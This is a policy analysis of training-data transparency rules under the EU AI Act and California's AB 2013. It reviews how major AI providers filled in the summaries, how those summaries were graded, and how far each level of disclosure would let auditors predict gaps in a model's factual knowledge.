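A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type (such as text) that the provider used, measured after filtering. At most 33 text datasets can therefore count as large. Wikipedia almost certainly would not for a model like OLMo 2, because it supplied less than 0.1% of that model's training tokens. The provider of such a model could describe Wikipedia in general terms without naming it.

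The list of domains may be the most detailed part of a summary. A domain is a site's main address, such as example.com, and a crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them. A provider must name the 10% of its crawled domains that supplied the most content, which would be 100,000 domains for a provider that had crawled a million. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. But the rule covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. Many providers also use Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web compiled by a non-profit. The form classes this archive as a public dataset, so the provider names only the archive, not the sites in it.

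The Commission requires less detail about filtering. Providers describe how they remove illegal content, but the Commission excludes from that description any selection meant to make the model more capable. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset gives its "general approach" to choosing that part. One sentence would probably meet this requirement but, as with C4's word list, it might not reveal which subjects lost text.

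The summary covers post-training as well as pretraining, but not documents that a model looks up while answering. A company that modifies an existing model describes only the data it added, and links to the original model's summary if one exists. If the original dates from before August 2025, its provider may not publish a summary until 2027, so outsiders may have no description of the original training data until then.

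In explanatory point 11, the Commission lists research among the aims and hopes that academic institutions will be able to "critically evaluate" a particular model's limitations. For anyone interested in knowledge gaps, this fits badly with point 22, which says that providers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data sources. The Commission presents this as a balance with trade secrets, and requires specific details only where someone needs them to exercise a right under EU law. It counts freedom of science among those rights, yet nearly all the detailed fields seem designed for copyright holders. A publisher who wants to know whether a provider copied its website needs to find a name on a list, but a researcher who wants to predict errors needs to know the amounts of data, for the reasons given earlier.

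The form also has optional boxes for extra information, such as the size of each dataset. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer requests about whether they used protected content from a site missing from the published list.

The Commission reserved the right to revise the form before enforcement began, but it does not appear to have changed the questions. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, still has the original fields and size bands.

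### California's version

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must address 12 categories of information, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The categories include the sources or owners of the data, how the developer cleaned it, when it was collected and when the developer first used it. Developers must also state whether the data includes copyrighted, personal or synthetic material.

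California's law does not define how much detail a high-level summary needs, and it allows estimates, ranges and generalised descriptions. It has no equivalent of the EU's 3% threshold for naming datasets or the EU's list of crawled domains.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first to file. OpenAI wrote a short narrative, while Anthropic went through the categories one by one and added that it collects public data with a general-purpose web crawler. Both described their data in broad categories, such as publicly available information, data from partners, user data and synthetic data, without naming any dataset or source. The descriptions are so similar that an auditor with only these filings would have no reason to expect the two companies' models to know different things.

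PYMNTS expects other developers to do likewise, though some may wait for the outcome of a lawsuit against the law.

### A slow start in Europe

For almost a year, the largest providers did not complete the EU form. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) is named after GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models, which all came out after the obligation took effect, GPT-5 only five days after. Instead of completing the form, each company put a short passage about training data in its model's technical documents. OpenAI's was one sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for providers.

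In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative (a public research project that develops the open Apertus models), the Polish open project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. They also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which did not mention the AI Act. That month, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that the leading developers had still published nothing to assess in March. They argued that if small teams could fill in the form without much trouble, well-funded companies could too.

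Open Future suspected that providers were waiting for someone else to publish first, and for the AI Office to gain its powers. It also suggested that they might not want to reveal how similar their training data is. The major providers may all train on essentially the same public text, in which case complete summaries would list almost identical domains. This was speculation, since those summaries did not yet exist. If it is right, a full list of domains would be a poor guide to how one company's models differ from another's.

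The large providers began publishing summaries shortly before enforcement started. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 26 June 2026, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, is dated 2 July. xAI's first summary, for Grok 4.5, followed later that month.

These early summaries confirmed that the size bands were too broad. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 models and found six in the top band for text, five in the middle and none at the bottom. The top band included Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters. The questions about sources distinguished providers better. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six kinds of data (public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic), while the first Apertus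 models used only public datasets and Bria 3.2 used only licensed images. Google had answered only three of the six questions.

A "yes" doesn't show how much data it covers. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a provider that bought one small dataset ticks the same box as one that trained mostly on licensed text. Maynard also notes that nobody outside the companies audits the answers and that there is no official register of summaries. Anyone who wants to compare them has to search company websites, help pages and code repositories.

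### How the summaries score

Blankvoort and colleagues at Mozilla and Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have devised a way to grade summaries, and the lab publishes the grades. The method breaks the form into 242 questions, such as whether the provider lists its crawlers and whether the links work. An evaluator gives each answer 1 point if it is sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient and none if insufficient, then multiplies the points by a weight from 1 to 25 that reflects the question's importance.

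Each summary gets two grades. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether readers can obtain and understand it. Each grade is based on the percentage of available points that the provider earned. AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* sets the minimum at 95% for an A+, 80% for a B+, 50% for a C and 25% for a D.

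By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. The table gives a selection from the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

| Provider | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
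| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Ten summaries have at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness. They come from Pleias (a French developer of open models), the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Bria AI, Hugging Face and Domyn, none of which makes a leading commercial chatbot. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries have a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight all have a D+ for usefulness. Microsoft's summaries for its newer models mostly have a C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness, so Phi-4 is not typical of the company.

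AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives a large provider's training data summary 67.6% for transparency and 47.5% for usefulness. The summary loses points because it names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl, has no proper list of crawled domains, and does not list the languages in the data. Its section on public datasets earns under 8% of the points for usefulness.

These grades are only a rough guide to whether a summary would help an auditor find knowledge gaps, because Blankvoort and colleagues designed them around the purposes of the law, especially the exercise of legal rights. The four questions about the list of crawled domains each have a weight of 25. An auditor would also want to know the size of each public dataset, but reporting it has a weight of only 3 because the form makes it optional. Questions that do not apply are not counted, so a provider with few kinds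 of data has fewer ways to lose points. Bria 3.2 has an A+ for usefulness partly because a model trained only on licensed images requires little disclosure.

The evaluators also have no access to the training data, so they assume that an answer is correct unless the summary contradicts itself. One person scores each summary and another reviews the scores. Blankvoort and colleagues recorded no disagreement over the first five summaries, but the second person did not score them independently.

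A small mistake can change a grade a lot. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) gave the Apertus project's first summary 92.9% for transparency. In August, the lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the summary for the next version, Apertus 1.5, only 54.2%, although the lab considered it about as good in most other respects. The project had ticked "yes" for crawlers but left out the follow-up answers. It did the same for synthetic data, yet the lab gave that section 100%. By December the lab's index showed a B+ and an A+ for Apertus 1.5, so either the project had corrected its answers or the lab had reconsidered them.

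The lab also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may not need their own summaries, because the Commission lets a provider use one summary for several models if the contents would be identical. The summary for a model based on an earlier one needs to cover only the added data. OpenAI applies its answers for GPT-6 Astra to all later releases of the model, and the lab's index has no separate entry for GPT-6.2 Astra. In August the lab asked why OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was still on the list in December.

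### Two summaries compared

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra differs from the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, although both answer the same questions and the two models were released within two months of each other.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Over 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens, specified as 17 trillion |
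| Languages | Multilingual, with strong English coverage and "substantial" coverage of EU languages | Over 1,000 languages, in proportion to the amount of web text in each |
| Latest data | Some data collected no later than 6 August 2026 | Pretraining data up to 28 April 2026 |
| Large public text datasets | Common Crawl, with no version or link | Six named datasets, with links |
| Licensed data | "Other", an answer that is not on the form | No |
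| Other private datasets | Yes, none named | No |
| Crawled websites | Names the crawler, GPTBot, and gives kinds of site | Yes, with no details |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | No |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | Yes, with no details |

An auditor could do much more with the Swiss answers. The six datasets include filtered web pages, educational web pages, educational PDF documents, legal texts and computer code. All are public, so anyone can download them and count how often they mention a subject. The Swiss team also says it particularly emphasized law, medicine and science, giving examples such as a collection of Swiss court decisions. It has published the code that prepared the text for the first version of Apertus and promises to do so for version 1.5. The code matters because the team removed some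 of the downloaded text, including documents that a classifier judged toxic and pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling.

Even so, the Swiss summary does not give the size of each text dataset, so an auditor would have to work out the mixture from the linked material. The team used an optional field to disclose an unusual training choice, which was to skip the prediction of about one token in every 50 to stop the model from memorising long passages word for word. No compulsory field covers such choices.

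OpenAI's answers are longer in several places but less specific. OpenAI describes the text as a mixture of general web content, reference materials, technical documentation, source code and other text. It says the corpus "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage", which could be true of a corpus with almost any set of gaps. On licensed data, it says its partnerships "may include" access to archives and other unpublished content, rather than answering yes or no.

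In the field for crawled domains, OpenAI lists kinds of site rather than domain names, including academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services and regional portals. This is a slight clue that patents may be prominent, as they were in C4. OpenAI gives the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015, so the earliest pages presumably came from someone else's collection.

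The most interesting answer for an auditor is about synthetic data. OpenAI reports that it uses specialised models to write extra text for domains, languages and tasks where training data is "comparatively scarce". The company has evidently identified some subjects that its corpus covers thinly, but it does not name them, and the form does not require it to. It also does not say how much text it added, so an outsider could not tell whether the model is still weak in these subjects or has become strong in them.

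### Missing websites and archive versions

Other companies besides OpenAI have left out the domain names. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published by AI Accountability Lab on 7 August, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, but the lab found no information in Anthropic's summaries about which domains the company had scraped.

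Providers disclose more about how they crawl the web than about what they collect. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names its crawler, ClaudeBot, and describes how it treats paywalls and requests from website owners. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* accepts this description but finds too little detail about the content. Google's summary for its open model Gemma 4 answers the question about domains by listing kinds of websites, such as educational, government, legal and research sites.

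In August the lab also found that most providers did not state which version of Common Crawl they had used. The archive periodically publishes new versions, each from a different period of crawling. An outsider who knew the version could at least search the pages the provider selected from. GPT-6 Astra's summary, published almost four weeks after the lab's criticism, includes neither the version nor the domain names. The December grades do not suggest much improvement elsewhere, since none of the companies behind the leading chatbots got above a C for usefulness.

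The lab also objected to vague wording. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. OpenAI uses both phrases for GPT-6 Astra. If a provider says only that it may have used a filter, an auditor cannot infer that any text is missing.

### Enforcement to date

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. It asked companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models, additional questions about their further obligations. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had previously been very cooperative and now expects providers to have their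 documents ready. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

The AI Office is investigating whether the public summaries comply with the law, according to a Euractiv report that the AI Accountability Lab cites. The office can check whether a provider has completed the form properly and request corrections, but it will not check whether the provider trained on a particular work. Missing summaries and empty domain lists would be the obvious cases to pursue, because the form's instructions on these are explicit. Enforcement could not produce a breakdown of the training data by subject, because the form does not ask for one.

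The threat of enforcement may already have had some effect. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December it had also graded summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, with results from C+ to D.

Providers have given few public answers to their critics. Blankvoort and colleagues invited the four organisations that published the first clearly labelled summaries to discuss the results. Only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account in its next summary.

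## How much could a researcher predict at each level of detail?

A law could require far more than the EU form does, from a complete list of websites to access to the training text. Longer descriptions of where the text came from would probably add little to what auditors can already estimate from public corpora, but figures for individual subjects could improve their predictions a good deal.

### What laws aim for and what they require

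Shen and colleagues sort disclosures by what the provider must hand over. The lowest level is documentation, such as summary statistics, sources and the steps taken to clean the data. The EU form and California's law require only this. The next level is access to the data. With membership access, an outsider submits a document and learns whether it is in the corpus. With subset access, they receive part of the data or some samples, and with full access they receive everything.

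A "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies disclose. For example, lawmakers may want people to be able to find out whether a model was trained on their personal data. People can learn from documentation that a corpus contains personal data, but not whether it contains theirs. They would need membership access to find that out, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it.

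The paper lists 14 aims of data transparency, including aims related to personal information, data quality, copyright, fair testing of models and the treatment of data workers, and gives the least disclosure that would serve each one. None of the aims is to find the subjects on which a model lacks facts. The closest is to check whether the data represent a group of customers or society in general, and Shen and colleagues think an auditor needs a large random sample or the full data to do this. Another aim is to help people judge whether to trust a model's predictions for someone like them, and for this they consider documentation enough. That seems too optimistic for factual questions, because a list of sources does not show how much text covers a subject.

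The judiciary committee that examined California's AB 2013 saw transparency as a way to address hallucinations, among other problems, according to Shen and colleagues. But in response to industry objections, lawmakers weakened the requirement from "a description" of the data to the present "high-level summary". In Europe, Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) suggested that researchers who study hallucination might benefit from knowing which subject areas each dataset covers, but the EU form has no field for this.

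### An example: minor Latvian politicians

Suppose an auditor wants to predict what share of 100 closed-book questions about minor Latvian politicians a model will answer correctly. The questions cover facts such as which party a town councillor belonged to or where a former member of parliament was born. In a public corpus, the auditor finds that a typical politician in the questions appears with the right answer in 30 documents. The provider's corpus could plausibly contain a tenth as many such documents, or ten times as many.

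A researcher can use the results for the largest BLOOM model to roughly estimate accuracy from the number of relevant documents. The model answered 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase. The document numbers in this table are invented.

| What the provider discloses | Plausible relevant documents per question | Predicted correct answers |
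|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3–300 | 20–40% |
| Today's EU summary | 3–300 | 20–40% |
| A full list of domains | 10–300 | 25–40% |
| A mixture table by language and subject | 10–100 | 25–35% |
| A counting service | 20–50 | 28–32% |
| The whole corpus | 25–35 | 29–30% |

These ranges cover only uncertainty about the data, not about how much a newer model would learn from the same documents or how often it would abstain. With 100 questions, chance could also move the measured result by about nine points either way.

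Doubling the number of documents adds only about three points, so auditors need a rough count for each subject but not an exact one.

### Today's EU summary

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would not change the auditor's range, because "substantial" coverage of the EU's official languages, which include Latvian, could mean three relevant documents per politician or 300.

The size bands do not help either. The middle one spans a factor of 10,000, whereas BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled over a factor of 1,000 in relevant documents. If two providers at opposite ends of the band each took the same share of their text from the same kinds of Latvian sites, a typical politician with one relevant document in the smaller corpus would have about 10,000 in the larger. The predicted accuracy would be 15% for the smaller corpus and 55% for the larger. This is an extreme case, since nobody builds a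 leading chatbot from a billion tokens. But even an exact total could not help an auditor rank one subject against another, because it is a single number for the whole corpus.

Collection dates are more informative. OpenAI's latest collection date is 6 August 2026, and Latvia's parliamentary election was due that October, so the model could not have learned from this data who won a seat. Even today's summary therefore supports a confident prediction about a narrow set of facts, though an auditor could usually make the same prediction without it. The dates don't help predict gaps in facts about councillors who left office in 2015.

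### A list of websites

With a full list of domains, the auditor could check whether the provider had crawled the websites of the Latvian parliament, the national news outlets and the regional newspapers. If all of these were listed, the auditor could rule out that the corpus had almost no text about Latvian politics. In the example, this raises the bottom of the range from three documents to ten. It does not lower the top, because the list does not show how much text came from each domain.

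A list of only the largest domains would be much less useful. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* gives figures for FineWeb, a public collection of web pages from 4 million domains.

| Domains listed | Share of all domains | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Largest 100 | 0.0025% | 5% |
| Largest 1,000 | 0.025% | 13% |
| Largest 10,000 | 0.25% | 28% |

A list of the 10,000 largest domains would still leave out 72% of the pages. It would almost certainly omit a small town council's website, which may be the only place that lists a councillor's party and date of birth. The EU rule requires large companies to disclose more. A largeSprovider that had crawled as many domains as FineWeb covers would list the top 10%, or 400,000 domains, which probably hold well over half of the pages. A small company would list no more than 1,000 domains, which hold about 13% of the pages.

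Hugging Face argues that such lists are still valuable because anyone can visit the named sites and examine what they contain, so the provider doesn't have to predict every question. That argument is persuasive for a publisher or someone studying the general character of a corpus. The 20 largest domains in MassiveWeb, an older Google DeepMind dataset, held 15% of its data and gave a good sense of what its creators had favoured. But the largest sites tend to be the ones an auditor could most easily have guessed.

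Large sites also contain rare facts, and a researcher cannot always tell from a domain name whether the provider collected them. An entry for wikipedia.org would not show whether the provider used the Latvian edition or only the English one. The list would also omit every Latvian site whose text came from Common Crawl.

### Common Crawl versions and undisclosed filters

If the provider named the versions of Common Crawl it used, the auditor could download them and count the relevant documents for each Latvian politician. Suppose there were 120 per politician (again an invented number), which would be the most the provider could have taken from that source. If the provider's filters had kept 60% of them, 72 would remain, and the predicted accuracy would be about 34%. If the filters had kept 5%, six would remain, and the prediction would be about 23%. The uncertainty about filtering would therefore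 affect the prediction as much as a tenfold difference in the number of documents.

Naming the version therefore helps most when the provider kept nearly everything or published its filters. It also helps when no version mentions a councillor, because the model must then have learned about them from another source or not at all. But a provider that also has its own crawler, licensed archives and synthetic text could have obtained information about the councillor from those.

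Some filtering rules are specific enough for outsiders to apply themselves. The Swiss National AI Institute removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages collected as far back as 2013. Website owners usually opt out in a public file, robots.txt. If a Latvian regional newspaper had blocked AI crawlers by that date, the auditor could expect its whole archive to be missing, however prominent it was in Common Crawl. OpenAI also says it takes steps to apply such opt-outs to public web datasets, but this wording is vaguer, so the prediction would be less certain. By contrast, the auditor could not predict anything from OpenAI's references to "quality filtering", because they do not know what counts as quality or whether Latvian council minutes would pass.

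Membership access could solve much of this problem. The auditor could pick 100 pages about Latvian politicians at random from the right version of Common Crawl and ask whether each is in the corpus. If 40 were, the provider probably kept between 30% and 50% of such pages. That would leave 36 to 60 documents per politician from this source, which would give predictions of 31–33%. A service that only answers yes or no could therefore be almost as useful as one that counts documents.

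But the method depends on a clear definition of "in the corpus". Shen and colleagues warn that inclusion is fuzzy, because a corpus may contain a paraphrase, a translation or a slightly changed copy of a page. A provider that tested only for exact copies could report that a page was absent even though the model had been trained on the same facts elsewhere.

### A mixture table by language and subject

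Suppose the provider published a table of how its text divides by language and subject. It reports 12 trillion tokens, of which 0.05%, or 6 billion, are in Latvian. Of these, 5% concern politics and government, which makes 300 million tokens, or 500,000 documents of 600 tokens each. (All these numbers are invented.)

Most of that text would be about presidents, prime ministers and party leaders. If half of it concerned 2,500 minor politicians, each would have 100 documents on average. If only 5% did, each would have ten. The table would not show this split, though a public corpus could help the auditor estimate it. "Latvian politics" is a narrow category by the standards of any existing form, but it still combines people about whom a model should be able to answer questions well with people who hardly appear in its training data.

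The table would be most useful where the provider's corpus differs from ordinary web text. If Latvian political text were ten times rarer than in public corpora, perhaps because of a badly chosen filter, the predicted accuracy would fall by about ten points. An auditor could not discover this shortage from public statistics. If the provider's shares matched the public ones, the table would only confirm the auditor's existing prediction. That is probably the case for languages in Apertus 1.5, because the Swiss National AI Institute kept them in proportion to the web.

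### Language share as a predictor

A table of languages alone would be much easier to produce than one that also covered subjects. The evidence is mixed on whether a model makes things up more often in languages with little training text.

The largest study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025), found no such relationship. It tested 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters in 30 languages. GPT-4 wrote over 51,000 questions in total about Wikipedia articles in each language, and a trained detector looked for false passages in the models' long answers. The researchers then corrected for the detector's known rates of false alarms and missed errors. The share of false tokens did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with the size of its Wikipedia. The share was lowest in Sindhi, at 5.8%, although the Sindhi Wikipedia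 has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew, at 16.8%.

This null result has several possible explanations besides a true lack of connection. The questions for each language came from that language's own Wikipedia, so the Sindhi questions may have covered better-known subjects than the Hebrew ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained the detector on machine-translated examples and had human labels for only five languages, all with plenty of text, so detector errors could have hidden a real trend. Models also tended to write shorter answers in languages they handled less well, which reduced the number of false statements but not the rate.

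Other studies do find more errors in smaller languages. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner and Taïk, 2024) compared biographies that models wrote in 19 languages with Wikipedia. Hallucination rates varied, especially between languages with a lot of text online and those with little. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) found a consistent order across five models, from fewest errors to most: English, German, Danish and Icelandic. The four larger models included at least one unsupported passage in 1–3% of English answers and 18–27% of Icelandic answers.

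Thoresen and Smart gave the models a text that contained the answer, so their study measured how faithfully a model reads a language rather than what it remembers. They also warn that their detector may raise more false alarms in smaller languages. Their result is a good reason to expect trouble in Icelandic, but it does not show that the model lacks facts about Iceland.

Abstention may explain part of the disagreement. As in OpenAI's Māori example, a model with little knowledge in a language may abstain more often, so its hallucination rate need not rise. A language's share of the training data is therefore probably a better predictor of gaps in a model's knowledge than of how often it hallucinates.

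The auditor also has to decide which language matters. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) examined questions whose content belongs to a particular language. Asking and answering in that language raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Korean content, 19 for Hindi, and about 10 for Chinese and Japanese. The gain appeared in all ten models. Models would therefore probably score differently on the Latvian questions in Latvian than in English, and a single language's share of the training data could not predict both scores.

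A model may learn a fact about a well-known subject in English and recall it in another language, but this is unlikely to help much with facts about minor politicians. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a small model trained on English. They deleted every sentence from a Persian dataset that mentioned the people and things they planned to ask about, and continued training the model on the remaining text. They then tested it with five-option multiple-choice questions.

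The model got 41.5% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian when the subject was known worldwide, but only 25% when the subject was Persian. Its predecessor, which had no Persian training, did about as well on the Persian subjects. A typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, while a typical worldwide subject appeared 196,000 times. The 25% figure is based on only about 24 facts. The model also had just 572 million parameters, and larger models may transfer more knowledge between languages. Still, the experiment suggests that a large English corpus would not make up for missing Latvian text.

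### A counting service

A counting service would let the auditor count mentions of each politician without seeing the text. Infini-gram, which researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, already does this for open corpora. It can count a phrase in trillions of tokens within a fraction of a second. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All the positions where "Jānis Bērziņš" begins are next to each other in this list, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them is the count. For five trillion tokens, finding each end takes about 42 halvings. Infini-gram can also count places where two phrases occur near each other, such as a politician's name and a party.

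OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute released in 2025, uses the same index to find long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. It then shows the documents that contain them. This can help a user investigate a doubtful answer, but it is less suitable for forecasting because the model has to answer first. A match also does not prove that the document caused the answer or that the answer is true.

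Counting how often a name appears is harder in Latvian than in English. Latvian names change with their grammatical role, so Jānis Bērziņš becomes Jāņa Bērziņa in the possessive and Jānim Bērziņam when someone gives him something. English articles often drop the accents, and Russian ones use Cyrillic. Bērziņš is also one of the most common surnames in Latvia, so many results would be about other people. Oji and colleagues had a similar problem in Persian, where they needed ten pairs of spellings to search for the fact that Einstein worked in physics.

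They also found that searching for both names in the same sentence misses much of what a model learns from. After training on the full Persian text, their model answered 46.6% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell only to 40% when they deleted every sentence containing both the subject and the answer, but to 32.4% when they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text made almost no difference. The model had apparently combined facts from neighbouring sentences. A service that counted only sentences would underestimate the evidence for an answer, so it should also count documents or longer passages.

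Because of these difficulties, the range in the example is still 20 to 50 documents at this level. The auditor could narrow it by searching for more spellings and leaving out the most ambiguous names. They would also need to know whether the service counts the text the provider collected or the text the model trained on, including repetitions.

### The whole corpus, or a sample of it

With the whole corpus, the auditor could read the documents, tell apart people with the same name and check whether a page actually states the answer. In the NanoKnow experiments, Gu and colleagues used their access to show a model about 200 words surrounding the answer in its own training data before asking the question. If a model answers correctly with this passage but not without it, the auditor knows that the model understood the question but failed to recall the answer.

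In the example, this narrows the prediction from 28–32% to 29–30%. A test with 100 questions could not detect such a small improvement. Full access is more useful for explaining errors, or for finding a filter that removed a whole subject, than for slightly refining one prediction. Auditors of Apertus 1.5 could already do much of this with the Latvian part of FineWeb-2, one of the model's public sources.

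A random sample might be almost as good for ranking subjects. If the corpus had 20 billion documents, a sample of one in every 1,000 would contain 20 million. A politician with 30 relevant documents would have only a 3% chance of appearing in it. But 2,500 such politicians would have 75,000 documents, and about 75 of those would be in the sample. The auditor could use these to estimate the average per politician to within about a quarter, and an error of that size would change the predicted accuracy by only one percentage point. The auditor would need to check that a few well-known names did not account for most of the documents.

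A sample also has an advantage over a mixture table, because the auditor can choose which subjects to examine. A provider that publishes a table has to decide in advance whether to give Latvian politics its own row, whereas an auditor with a sample could look for Latvian politicians and then for rare diseases. However, the sample would have to be random and come from the final training text. Shen and colleagues note that companies might respond to disclosure rules by selecting the data they show, and an outsider would find this hard to detect.

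### The Open Future and Mozilla proposal

A more detailed template already exists. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) proposed it in *Sufficiently detailed?* on behalf of the think tank Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation in June 2024, before the Commission wrote its own. They wanted it to serve researchers and consumers as well as copyright holders, and argued that transparency would help consumers understand a system's limitations and possible inaccuracies. They revised it that September in *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), after a workshop with experts from industry, universities and civil society.

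| | EU form | Revised proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands | The total number of tokens, and each dataset's size and share of the total |
| Crawled websites | Top 10% of domains, across all types of content | Top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of content, with weights |
| Languages | A general description | The languages in each dataset, with estimated proportions where feasible |
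| Subjects | No field | No field for subject areas |
| Filtering | A general description | Methods and cut-off points, and how they may have changed the data |
| Dates | The latest date, and the period of any crawling | A date range for each source |

According to Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), the Commission adopted the proposal's categories of data source but weakened much of the detail. One of Open Future's complaints is that the Commission asks for the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities" (text, images, audio and video) without saying how to compare the modalities. If a provider measured them all by file size, video sites could push most text sites off the list, including the news sites that an auditor of Latvian politics would look for.

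For a crawl as large as FineWeb, the proposal's list would have 100,000 or 200,000 domains instead of the EU's 400,000, but its weights would make it more useful. Suppose a Latvian news site supplied 0.001% of 12 trillion tokens, which is 120 million tokens or about 200,000 articles. If its online archive had 400,000 articles, the auditor could infer that the provider had used about half. This would partly reveal the effect of the filters, which an unweighted list cannot do. Together, the weights and the language proportions might narrow the prediction about as much as the mixture table in the example.

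The proposal would disclose less about subjects. It calls for each dataset's "domain", but its examples are broad categories such as data about people or about objects. The first version required the proportions of "relevant categories", such as linguistic and regional diversity, and the second requires only estimates where feasible. Neither version would make a provider report how much text covers politics, medicine or law, though Open Future later said hallucination researchers might need to know the subject areas.

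Providers could fill this gap with one additional field that reports the number of documents on each of several hundred subjects, rounded to the nearest power of ten. If a prediction rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, rounding would shift it by at most five points. The rounded counts would also reveal less about the exact mixture than a full table. A regulator would have to choose the subjects and the software that sorts the documents, because nobody could compare figures from providers that classified their text differently.

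## Could researchers find the gaps without any disclosure?

A table of document counts by subject would be worth demanding only if auditors could not rank the subjects similarly themselves, and they already have several ways to try. They can count how often each subject appears in public text, or they can question the model. If the provider has released the model's parameters, they can also search those for traces of the training data.

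### Public text as a stand-in

Public corpora closely resemble one another in the facts they cover. Kandpal and colleagues took the same trivia questions and ranked them by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora. The correlations between these rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order, and the lowest all involved Wikipedia. The Pile, a mixture of 22 sources, has 21 times as much text as OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, but their correlation was 0.96.

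If most counts lie within a factor of ten of the median (a standard deviation of one on a base-10 logarithmic scale) and the rank correlations are treated as ordinary ones, we can estimate how far off an auditor would be. An auditor who estimated one corpus's counts from another's, adjusting for total size, would typically be wrong by a factor of two at a correlation of 0.95 and about three at 0.87. If accuracy rises by ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, as it did for BLOOM, these errors would shift predicted accuracy by only three and five points, respectively.

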